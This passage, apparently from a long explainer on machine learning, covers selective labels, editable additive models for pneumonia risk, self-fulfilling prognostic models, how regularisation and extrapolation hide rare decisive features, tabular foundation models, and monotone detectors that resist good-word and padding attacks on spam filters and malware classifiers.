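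The coding also affects anyone who writes rules. In this database, a rule that flags heart rates below 20 would flag more than 90% of patients, even though a heart rate of zero should be a decisive feature.

### Outcomes nobody observed

Researchers knew which asthmatics had died, but in other fields the earlier decision can prevent anyone from observing the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court wants to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial, but it can observe this only for defendants whom a judge released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term the paper traces to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017.

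Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases 20 of them because they have supportive families and steady jobs, and jails the other 80. Two of the 20 miss their trial, so a model trained on the released defendants predicts a risk of 0.10 for everyone with this record. If 32 of the 80 in jail would have missed trial had they been released, the true risk for the group is 0.34. The model underestimates the risk because the judge relied on facts that are not in the data.

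The same happens in lending, where a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) adds that applicants also choose whether to accept the loan terms offered, again for reasons the bank may not know. Many correction methods assume that the recorded features capture everything that influenced the decision, which is doubtful for both judges and borrowers.

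*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes, in cases where experts consistently decide the same way. This helps when the outcome will never be observed, as with defendants who are legally ineligible for bail. But if the experts share a mistake, the model will learn it too. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compare five ways of handling unknown outcomes in Pennsylvania bail data, and treat the choice among them as both a legal and a statistical question.

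Test data have the same gap as training data. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. A test set of released defendants would confirm the score of 0.10.

### Additive models

Since test scores don't reveal these patterns, someone has to look inside the model. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 pneumonia patients with a type of model designed for this, the GA2M, or generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It adds up separate terms in log-odds:

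ln(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that depends on one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that depends on two. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces. Because the curves can bend, the risk can rise at both ends of a scale. In the pneumonia model, the curve for temperature is low from 36 °C to 40 °C, somewhat higher below 36 °C and much higher above 40.5 °C.

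The program first builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only that curve's feature, with each new tree correcting the remaining errors. It repeats this on 100 random resamples of the patients and averages the results. The spread among the resamples gives a rough error bar for each part of a curve. Next, the program searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter in combination. It ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 features and keeps the top few. Testing on held-out parts of the training data determines how many. Here it kept ten, for a total of 56 terms. Finally, it shifts each term so that its average over the training patients is zero, and sets β₀ so that the average predicted risk equals the observed death rate.

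On the test patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.854 without the pairs, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The gain over logistic regression is small, and much of it comes from the shape of the GA2M's curves. The regression grouped values into ranges that medical experts had drawn up, such as ages 40 to 54, and the GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it had to use the same ranges.

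The model's main advantage is that a doctor can read it as a set of graphs. A value above zero raises the patient's predicted risk, a value below zero lowers it, and each additional point multiplies the predicted odds of death by 2.7. The graphs for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were all below zero. The 1990s project had not noticed the last two. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with those conditions, like patients with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits those graphs.

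### Editing a term

An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because every term averages zero, removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole. But the data cannot provide the term's correct value. In the worked example, setting the term to zero gives asthmatics the same 11% predicted risk as everyone else, although their risk at home is 20%.

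Caruana warns that dropping variables such as asthma before training does not solve the problem. Without the asthma column, related features such as wheezing can absorb part of asthma's effect, which makes the error harder to find. It is safer to train with the column and edit the asthma term afterwards.

Reading every graph is practical for 56 terms but not for thousands. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model with more than 4,000 terms on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting the terms by importance. They consider both a term's effect on AUC and the largest amount it can add or subtract for any one patient. The second measure helps because sorting by effect on AUC would put a rare but dangerous condition near the bottom.

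*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets experts edit the curves on screen. A user can select part of a curve and flatten, smooth or delete it, or force it to rise, which applies a direction rule to that part only. The tool immediately shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy, both for all patients and for those affected, and keeps a history so that others can review or undo the change.

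Working with a physician, the team edited a model trained on the same pneumonia data. They removed the effect of asthma, which they called a conservative change because asthma should arguably raise the predicted risk. They also edited the age curve, which fell so sharply after 100 that the model gave the oldest patients the same risk as people 30 years younger. The team instead gave them the same risk as slightly younger patients, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Of the 28 patients affected in the sample, two who survived became false alarms.

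Another model predicted which of 26,564 children would receive treatment for sepsis, so its labels recorded which children doctors had treated, not which were ill. Its predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 39.4 °C and 40 °C. The physician suspected that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, delaying sepsis treatment until after the period the model covered. The team flattened the dip and also removed a fall in predicted risk among the children who breathed most slowly, for which they knew no physiological reason.

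An edit can also introduce an expert's own mistake. One of seven data scientists who tried the tool worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Another thought it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected trend. The seven also disagreed about a real example, a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five found the pattern sensible, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. A third refused to raise them without consulting finance experts.

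The accuracy display cannot settle such disputes. Correcting the asthma term should make the model fit the old records slightly worse, because asthmatics in those records survived more often. An edit based on a false belief would also worsen the fit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards do not stop users from adding harmful bias. The edit history at least records who made each change and why, so someone can later check the reason against outside evidence, such as a trial or outcomes in untreated patients.

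### Accurate models that harm patients

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a harmful model can keep predicting accurately after a hospital starts using it, so the hospital can't rely on failed predictions to reveal the harm. In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

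The following invented figures assume 100 patients in each group.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival when everyone is treated | 60% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Survival when the model decides | 60% | 10% | 0.77 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model ranks patients better than before because withholding treatment has widened the difference between the groups that the model predicts. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 even without extreme treatment effects.

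The asthma model's AUC, by contrast, would have fallen if the hospital had sent asthmatics home, because the patients with the lowest scores would have started dying more often than the rest. The AUC can also fall because a model is useful. If a hospital that used to treat nobody begins to treat high-risk patients and saves many of them, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUC falls. Withdrawing the model for that reason would harm patients.

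Calibration is no better as a safety check. In the table, the model predicts 30% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 10% now survive, so monitoring would show an error, but it would also show one if survival had risen to 50%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome. Their proofs so far cover only a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one.

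When such a model influences treatment, it can also create a selective labels problem, in which the outcomes that would show its errors are never observed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, including people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receive it.

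The most direct check is to measure what happens to patients when doctors use the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model to a random subset of doctors and compare their patients' average outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed much the same for pneumonia in 1997, because such a trial avoids sending patients home at random. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors could see the output of a mortality model. Hospitals used fewer resources, and the patients did no worse.

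## Why does fitting a function to data not produce rules?

In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma died less often, so a model that fitted those records well was bound to misjudge the risk from asthma. Fitting can also miss a rule that every relevant record supports. For example, an invented dataset has 100,000 patients, 2,000 of whom died. Ten patients had a lethal dose of a poison in their blood, and all ten died. The poison is a decisive feature, and no record contradicts the rule "flag anyone who has it".

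### Ten rows in 100,000

A model that ignores every feature and gives everyone the base rate of 0.02 has an average log loss of

−0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98 = 0.0980

or 9,804 summed over all the patients. The ten poisoned patients contribute 10 × 3.91 = 39.1 of this. Learning the rule perfectly removes the 39.1 and leaves the rest, so the average loss falls by 0.4%.

A weak but common feature can lower the loss more than the poison does. Suppose half the patients share some trait and die at a rate of 2.5%, while the other half die at 1.5%. Using the trait lowers the loss by about 0.7%, though it barely changes anyone's score. If the model has room for only one more feature, the training program will add the trait and leave out the poison.

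Rarity alone doesn't make the rule unlearnable. Without a constraint on the weights, logistic regression would keep raising the poison's weight, because every increase lowers the loss a little. But plain gradient descent raises it slowly, because it changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the average loss. At a step size of 1, the poison's weight grows by 10/100,000 × (1 − p) per step, where p is the score of the poisoned patients. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.5 takes about 49,000 passes over the data, and developers usually stop training once the loss on held-out data levels off. Methods that rescale the steps for each weight need fewer passes. A decision tree can't separate the ten poisoned patients from the rest if the developer requires at least 20 patients in each final group.

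### How a penalty shrinks rare evidence

Most developers also use regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from treating coincidences as laws. The common L2 version adds w²/2 to the total loss for each weight w. Its effect on the poison rule is easy to work out if we fix the intercept at the base rate, b = ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89. Suppose n patients have the feature and all of them died. The feature adds w to their log-odds, so their score is p = 1/(1 + e^−(b+w)), and the part of the loss that depends on w is

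J(w) = −n ln p + w²/2

Its slope is w − n(1 − p). At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

w = n(1 − p)

Since p itself depends on w, we have to solve this numerically.

| Patients with the feature, all of whom died | Weight w | Score p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.43 | 19% |
| 10 | 4.21 | 58% |
| 100 | 6.55 | 93% |

The same condition gives the number of examples the model needs to reach a threshold score t: n = (ln(t/(1−t)) − b)/(1 − t), rounded up. The model needs four examples to reach 0.22, eight to reach 0.5 and 61 to reach 0.9.

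This caution is often justified. The penalty amounts to a prior belief that a feature's weight is probably between about −2 and 2, so few features multiply the odds of death by more than 7. Suppose the table also has 10,000 irrelevant features, each present in a single patient. By chance, about 200 of them will belong to someone who died. A single death with the poison looks the same in the data as any of those 200 coincidences. A toxicologist can distinguish the poison from the coincidences only by using knowledge that is not in the table.

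If the risk of death were 2%, ten deaths out of ten would have a probability of 0.02¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷, so coincidence is no longer a serious explanation. Laplace's rule for estimating a rate, (n+1)/(n+2), puts the risk at 92%. The model still gives 58% because its penalty treats a large weight as equally implausible for every feature.

The result also depends on whether the developer first standardises the columns, as many do, by dividing each by its standard deviation. For a feature present in n of N rows, the standard deviation is about √(n/N). The penalty on w then shrinks to (n/N)w²/2, and the condition becomes w/N = 1 − p, which no longer depends on n. With 100,000 rows, the score is 99.99% whether the feature occurred in ten patients who died or in one. The model now follows both the poison rule and the 200 false ones.

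### Beyond the range of the data

A fitted function also gives scores for inputs unlike any in the training data, and there its mathematical form determines the answer. Suppose a hospital's patients had breathing rates r between 12 and 30 breaths a minute, and risk rose with the rate. Logistic regression might give

log-odds = −4 + 0.1(r − 16)

This puts the risk at 1.8% for a normal breathing rate of 16 breaths per minute and 6.9% for a rate of 30, which may match the records well. For a rate of 4, the log-odds are −5.2 and the risk is 0.5%. Someone who has almost stopped breathing therefore gets a lower predicted risk than a healthy person, and the predicted risk at a rate of zero is lower still.

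A decision tree makes a milder error. It can only split between values that occur in the data, so every rate below the lowest split gets the same score. A rate of 4 gets the same score as a rate of 12, which is a risk of about 1.2% if the tree matches the line at 12.

Many neural networks behave more like the line. Their basic unit is often the ReLU, max(0, z), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters an outer region and stays there. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that predictions become nearly straight lines almost as soon as the input leaves the training range, and proves a version of this for two-layer networks.

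Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, a paper presented at a conference in 2019, proved what this implies for confidence. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. For almost every x and every ε > 0, some α and some class k satisfy

P(class k | αx) ≥ 1 − ε

and the probability tends to 1 as α grows. With two classes the reason is short. In the outer region the log-odds are α(u·x) + c for a fixed vector u and constant c, so they go to plus or minus infinity unless u·x happens to be zero.

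The theorem requires that the network be piecewise linear in this sense, that no region give two classes identical weights, and that the inputs be unbounded. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on weights very mild, but the last condition limits where the theorem applies. Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and a breathing rate can't go below zero, so the theorem doesn't directly cover either. It applies better to sums of money or file sizes. It also doesn't specify which class will get the high score, so the network may classify a strange case as harmless with near-total confidence.

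Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't help. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, divides the log-odds by a constant, but they still go to infinity. Rejecting low-confidence cases doesn't catch these inputs either, because the classifier's confidence on them is high.

Several remedies change the model instead. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, estimate how common inputs like x are in the training data and in a broad collection of other data. As x becomes less typical of the training data, they blend the network's output with equal probabilities for all classes, and they prove that the blend takes over far from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, treat the weights of the last layer as uncertain, which replaces the log-odds f by

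z = f / √(1 + (π/8)v)

where v is the variance that this uncertainty gives to f. Far from the data, f and the square root both grow in proportion to the distance, so z levels off. It may level off at a high value, however. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, therefore add a source of variance that grows with the cube of the distance, which takes z to zero and the score to 0.5.

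None of these corrections moves a case across 0.5, because z always has the same sign as f and Meinke and Hein's blend keeps the classes in the same order. They can help if the threshold is lower. At 0.22, the system would flag the patient with a breathing rate of 4 once v exceeded about 40. It would also flag unusual but harmless cases, because the correction measures how unfamiliar a case is, not how dangerous it is.

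Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is also common in practice. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network to sort photographs into ten classes. Its average confidence on six sets of unrelated pictures and random noise was 84%, compared with 10% for a pure guess. Training it to be unsure about artificial, ambiguous images lowered this to about 31%. The error on normal test images rose from 5.8% to 7.5%, although the paper describes the method as not reducing accuracy.

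Some networks are less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets and found that predictions for unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms dominate the output. This doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues, because they scale one input up without limit, while a photograph of an unfamiliar object has no larger pixel values than one of a familiar object.

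Drifting to the base rate would not be reassuring in a hospital, because the most unusual patients would get a risk score of 0.02. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the constant output the model drifts toward is a cautious action. In their experiments, the model received +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, abstaining beats any fixed guess. But at a 2% base risk, always answering "safe" earns an average reward of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.90, so the model would drift toward "safe". Abstaining wins only if the developer sets the penalty for wrongly calling a patient safe at more than 49 times the reward for a right answer.

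### Equally good models that disagree

The breathing data fit other models as well as they fit the line. Adding 0.6 × max(0, 12 − r) to the line's log-odds changes nothing for rates from 12 to 30, so both models have the same loss on every training patient. At a rate of 4, however, the new model gives a risk of 40%. A penalty on the weights would wrongly select the line. No training patient has a rate below 12, so the penalty would set the extra term's weight to w = 0, as in the earlier condition when n = 0.

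*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random initial weights, then determine which model it returns. The asthma error was different because every retraining on the same records would reproduce it.

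One published example is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate, β, and the length of an infection, D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with infections of 10 days and β = 0.5 with infections of 3⅓ days. At the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first case and 9% in the second. More precise counts of early cases would not show which is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

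D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, built on the records of 703,782 US veterans. They trained 15 versions, using three types of network and five random starts for each. On ordinary test data, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well a model finds rare positive cases. When the team shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only in their random start changed their decisions mostly for different patients, so how much a version relied on hospital routine depended partly on its random start.

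Test scores may not even help a developer choose among the candidates. In another experiment, the team built 1,000 models that predict pressure in the eye from genes, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The models performed about equally well on British patients, but their performance varied much more on other patients. The rank correlation between performance on the two sets of patients was only 0.14.

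Retraining a model several times can expose some of this if the scores disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models of the same form share the same defaults. The straight line will score a breathing rate of 4 as safe however often a developer refits it. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that averaging the versions may do worse than choosing a good one by some further criterion. They recommend domain knowledge as that criterion, and expect it to reduce accuracy only slightly when many models fit equally well. The kidney model did just as well on ordinary test data after they removed the time stamps.

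### Why calibration and test scores look fine

As the hypothermia example showed, a calibrated model can be badly wrong about a small group. The model that predicts 0.02 for everyone is an extreme case. It is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that predicts 1 for the poisoned patients and 0.0199 for everyone else. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) makes the general point that always predicting the average outcome satisfies calibration.

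Calibration does not measure "grouping loss", which arises when cases with different true risks share a score. *Beyond calibration* (2022) splits a model's expected loss into calibration error, unavoidable uncertainty and grouping loss. Under squared error, the grouping loss of the 0.02-for-everyone model is about (10/100,000) × 0.98² = 0.000096, or 0.5% of its total squared error of 0.0196, if all the other patients run the same risk. The paper's method estimates a lower bound on grouping loss, and it detected such loss in pretrained image and language models. An upper bound is much harder to get, as *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out, so a developer can show that a model has grouping loss but can hardly rule it out.

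Other test measures are no more sensitive. The ten poisoned patients make up 0.5% of the deaths, so moving them to the top of the ranking raises the AUC by at most 0.005. A test set of 20,000 patients would contain two poisoned patients on average, and about one in seven such test sets would contain none. If the test set came from the same ward as the training data, no test patient would have a breathing rate of 4.

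*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter standard called multicalibration. It requires calibration within every sufficiently large subgroup that a given class of tests can pick out, such as every combination of four attributes. This would expose a fault in how a classifier handles a common condition, but it could miss one that affects ten patients in 100,000, because a group that small would fall below any reasonable minimum size.

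The minimum size guards against patterns that arise by chance. Suppose a table has 1,000 yes-or-no features, which form 499,500 pairs, and each pair occurs together in two test patients. At a 2% base risk, both patients will die by chance in about 200 of the pairs, and someone who searches all the pairs would have to investigate these false leads. If they already suspect the poison, they need to check only one group, and two deaths out of two would be strong evidence.

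### More data and pretrained models

More data solves part of the problem. With a million patients and the same L2 penalty, the poison would appear in about 100 of them, and the score would rise from 58% to 93%. Fitted models learn rules about common conditions, but for a condition that affects one patient in a million, the score would reach 90% only with about 61 million patients. A larger sample doesn't help with a condition that never occurs in the data. A larger sample from the same hospitals would not have corrected the asthma error either.

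A more ambitious reply is that pretraining can supply what a small table lacks. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained in advance on very many tables. The best known, TabPFN, takes a training table and a new row and predicts the row's outcome in one step, without being fitted to the new task. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) calls these models a new default for small and medium-sized tables, and *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) reports that TabPFN has outperformed the previous best methods on a wide variety of tasks.

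TabPFN learns about tables in general this way. A program generates its synthetic pretraining tables from random structural causal models, which are sets of equations in which some variables depend on others. No column in them is a breathing rate. As *MultiModalPFN* (2026) explains, the network's design also makes column order irrelevant, so position can't identify a feature either. The pretraining favours the kinds of relationship that were common in the random tables, and nothing in it marks slow breathing as deadly. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes the same limit in statistical terms, stating that the predictions are optimal and calibrated only for tasks whose structure the synthetic tables adequately capture.

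In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models fitted to data perform beyond the range of that data. They turned 114 mathematical word problems into tables in which a fixed calculation produces every answer, such as a price after discount and tax. For the main results, they gave each method about 100 rows of a table. TabPFN v2.5 gave the exact answer, rounded to a whole number, in 39.5% of cases when the test rows came from the same range, but in only 7.8% when they were the rows with the largest answers. With sixteen times more data, its accuracy rose by 22.5 percentage points on the same-range rows but by only 0.4 on the rows with the largest answers. Methods based on decision trees, which can't predict a value above the largest in their training data, got almost nothing right.

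The rows did contain enough information. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula built from arithmetic operations, answered every out-of-range question correctly in 72 of the 100 tables made from school-level problems. TabPFN did so in two. Requiring exact answers is a strict test, and TabPFN followed the general trend better than any other tabular method. Symbolic regression also had an advantage because arithmetic had produced the answers. Risk of death follows no such formula, so the same search might do much worse on patients. Still, the experiment shows that assuming the right form of function can produce correct out-of-range answers when adding rows can't.

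*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. It compares TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, a method in which the user states in advance how smooth the unknown function is. On one test function with ten inputs and 100 data points, the Gaussian process's typical error was 1% of the outcome's standard deviation, and TabPFN's was 51%. On another function, with 400 points, TabPFN's error was 11%, and the Gaussian process's was higher, at 34%, because the assumed smoothness suited that function poorly.

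These comparisons concern numerical predictions. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tests nine tabular foundation models on classification, using people unlike those in the training table, such as voters from another region. Performance generally fell, with AUC gaps of 0.003 to 0.060. The paper also compares pretraining on real and synthetic tables, but this comparison is weak evidence because the paper lists one model, TabFM, under real data and then describes its training tables as synthetic. The drops in AUC are modest, but because AUC averages over everyone, it could stay high even if a model failed completely on ten patients.

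A model pretrained on tables can break even rules that hold for every table. Suppose a model predicts a patient's overall risk of death, the chance of sepsis, and the risk of death with and without sepsis. The overall risk must equal the average of the risks with and without sepsis, weighted by the chance of each case. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) tests this requirement and one other consistency condition, and every model in the study violates both. The true probabilities satisfy both conditions, so each violation sets a minimum on how far the model's predictions are from the truth.

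## How can harmless features outweigh decisive ones in malware detection?

In the hospital tests, healthy readings could cancel a dangerous one because the models added up evidence. Many malware detectors work the same way, but an attacker, unlike a patient, can deliberately add harmless features to offset the malicious ones.

Suppose the malicious code in a file brings a detector's total to +4 in log-odds, a score of 98%. The malware's author then adds 60 harmless items with a weight of −0.1 each. The total falls to 4 − 60 × 0.1 = −2, and the score to 12%, although the malicious code still does the same damage. Only 41 items are needed to bring the score below a threshold of 50%. Doubling the weight of the malicious code to +8 raises that number to just 81, so no finite weight can make the code decisive if the author can add unlimited harmless items.

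The negative weights accurately reflect the training files, in which those items were more common in harmless programs. As with asthma and pneumonia, the pattern stops holding when behaviour changes, in this case because people add the items to lower the score.

### Good words and the Cylance case

Spam filters had this problem before malware detectors did. A common type, naive Bayes, gives each word the weight ln(P(word | spam)/P(word | legitimate)), which is negative for words more common in legitimate mail. Spammers learned to add such "good words" to their messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested naive Bayes and logistic regression filters built from about 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the previously blocked spam past either filter, even when the sender had no access to the filter.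 Senders who could test messages on the filter needed at most 30 words.

The logistic regression spam filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to defeat. At the same rate of false alarms, it missed 31% fewer spam messages, but it relied on more extreme weights. The most effective attack needed only nine words to defeat it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. A stronger penalty on large weights increased the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but logistic regression remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

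Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective, and it restored both filters to roughly their original performance. Once spammers overuse a word, a retrained filter stops treating it as a sign of legitimate mail. But retraining doesn't protect against words that spammers haven't started using yet.

In 2019 the same weakness appeared in Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning, describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber got the product to accept known malware by adding harmless-looking text to the files. The method reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance reported a 50% success rate from its own tests. The warning does not resolve the difference, but an attacker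 would need little effort at either rate.

Cylance issued a fix within three days of learning about the problem. It added checks for tampering, made the model detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said it had fully fixed the flaw. But the CERT Coordination Center expected that the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave enough room for tampering. It inferred this from attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder. It advised developers to keep using traditional signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

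### Features that can only raise the score

A more thorough repair is to forbid any feature from lowering the score. In a detector that adds up weights, this means no weight may be negative, so the 60 harmless items can't bring the file's score below 98%. Researchers call a detector monotone when it applies this direction rule to every feature.

A monotone detector scores a whole file at least as high as it would score any part of that file alone. If an artificial file containing only a decisive feature reaches the threshold, so does every other file with that feature. Checking that one file is therefore enough to establish a floor rule.

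Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained spam filters and malware detectors whose weights could not be negative. An attacker who knew the weights of an ordinary spam filter could get every spam message through by adding seven words on one dataset and four on another. Under the constraint, words that indicate legitimate mail had a weight of zero, so adding them could not get spam through. Accuracy without an attack fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first dataset and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second.

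The constraint lowers accuracy because some harmless programs share features with malware. An ordinary detector can clear these programs by also counting features that suggest they are harmless, but a monotone detector can't. To avoid flagging them, it has to require more evidence of malice from every file, so it misses more malware. For MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, the constraint reduced the share of malware detected from 97.2% to 88.8% and barely changed the share of alarms that were correct.

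The constrained MalConv should have been impossible to evade by adding content, but 0.6% of the malicious files still evaded it. Fleshman and colleagues traced this to the filler that MalConv uses to bring every file to the same length. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average and so had more filler, which the network learned to treat as slightly suspicious. The network was monotone in its inputs, but adding content to a file could lower one of those inputs by leaving less room for the suspicious filler. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the filler to have no effect.

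### Choosing the features

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, first asked whether an attacker could easily add each type of feature, remove it or do both. A program can easily open extra files or import library functions that it never uses, but it can't easily stop opening the files it needs for its attack. Features that are easy to add but hard to remove are suitable for a monotone detector. The team dropped features that attackers can easily both add and remove, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept eight of the 13 feature categories, one of them only in part.

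Some evidence that a program is harmless remains usable under this approach. Anyone can strip a digital signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to get one from a trusted company such as Microsoft or Dell. Incer and colleagues therefore recorded the absence of each trusted signature as a suspicious feature. A signed program gets a lower score than an unsigned one, and the detector is still monotone. This is safe only as long as attackers can't obtain the signatures.

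The data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and covered more than 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. A program counted as malicious if at least four products flagged it. For each of five dates, the team trained detectors on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. They used XGBoost, which can enforce direction rules while it builds its trees. The ordinary detector found 74.6% of the malware on average, with false alarms on 0.9% of harmless programs. The monotone detector found 61.9%, with false alarms on 1.0%.

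Incer and colleagues call this drop of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It varied between 8 and 20 points across the five dates. The ordinary detector used all of the roughly 200,000 features and the monotone one only about half, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from the constraint and how much from the missing features.

### Using both kinds of detector

A system can recover most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a file if either one does. On one test date, Incer and colleagues combined an ordinary detector that found 69% of the malware with a monotone one that found 56%. Together they found 73% at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, close to the 74% an ordinary detector found alone. If attackers add enough harmless content to fool the ordinary detector completely, the system still finds the 56%. That is less than the 62% a monotone detector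 could find alone on that date, because the two detectors must share one allowance of false alarms.

Microsoft adopted the idea in its Defender antivirus software in late 2018, citing the work of Incer and colleagues. By mid-2019 it was using three monotone models alongside its unconstrained ones. It reported that the monotone models detected less malware overall, as expected, but that one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. The company gave no false-alarm rate for that model, so it is unclear how often it also flagged harmless files.

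Defender combines its models with a "stacked ensemble", in which another model takes their scores as inputs. This differs from flagging a file whenever either detector does. If the final model adds up the scores, harmless content that lowers an unconstrained model's score could also lower the total, even though the monotone model's score stays high. Microsoft doesn't specify in its account whether the final model prevents this.

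Defender's monotone models also ignore digital certificates, which Incer and colleagues had treated as hard to obtain. According to Microsoft, attackers have often impersonated real businesses to get trusted certificates, and the ransomware LockerGoga carried one. Incer and colleagues had limited their list to well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, so it might have left out many of the abused certificates. But attackers' ability to add a feature can change after training.

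A monotone score has another advantage when a detector watches a program as it runs, because the score never falls as the log of the program's behaviour grows. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) compared detectors trained on such logs. On complete logs, the ordinary network had an almost perfect AUC of 0.999998, compared with 0.994 for the best monotone one. In real use, the software has to stop a program as soon as its score crosses the threshold, so the result depends on the highest score at any point in the run. By that measure, the monotone network still had an AUC of 0.994, while the ordinary network's AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

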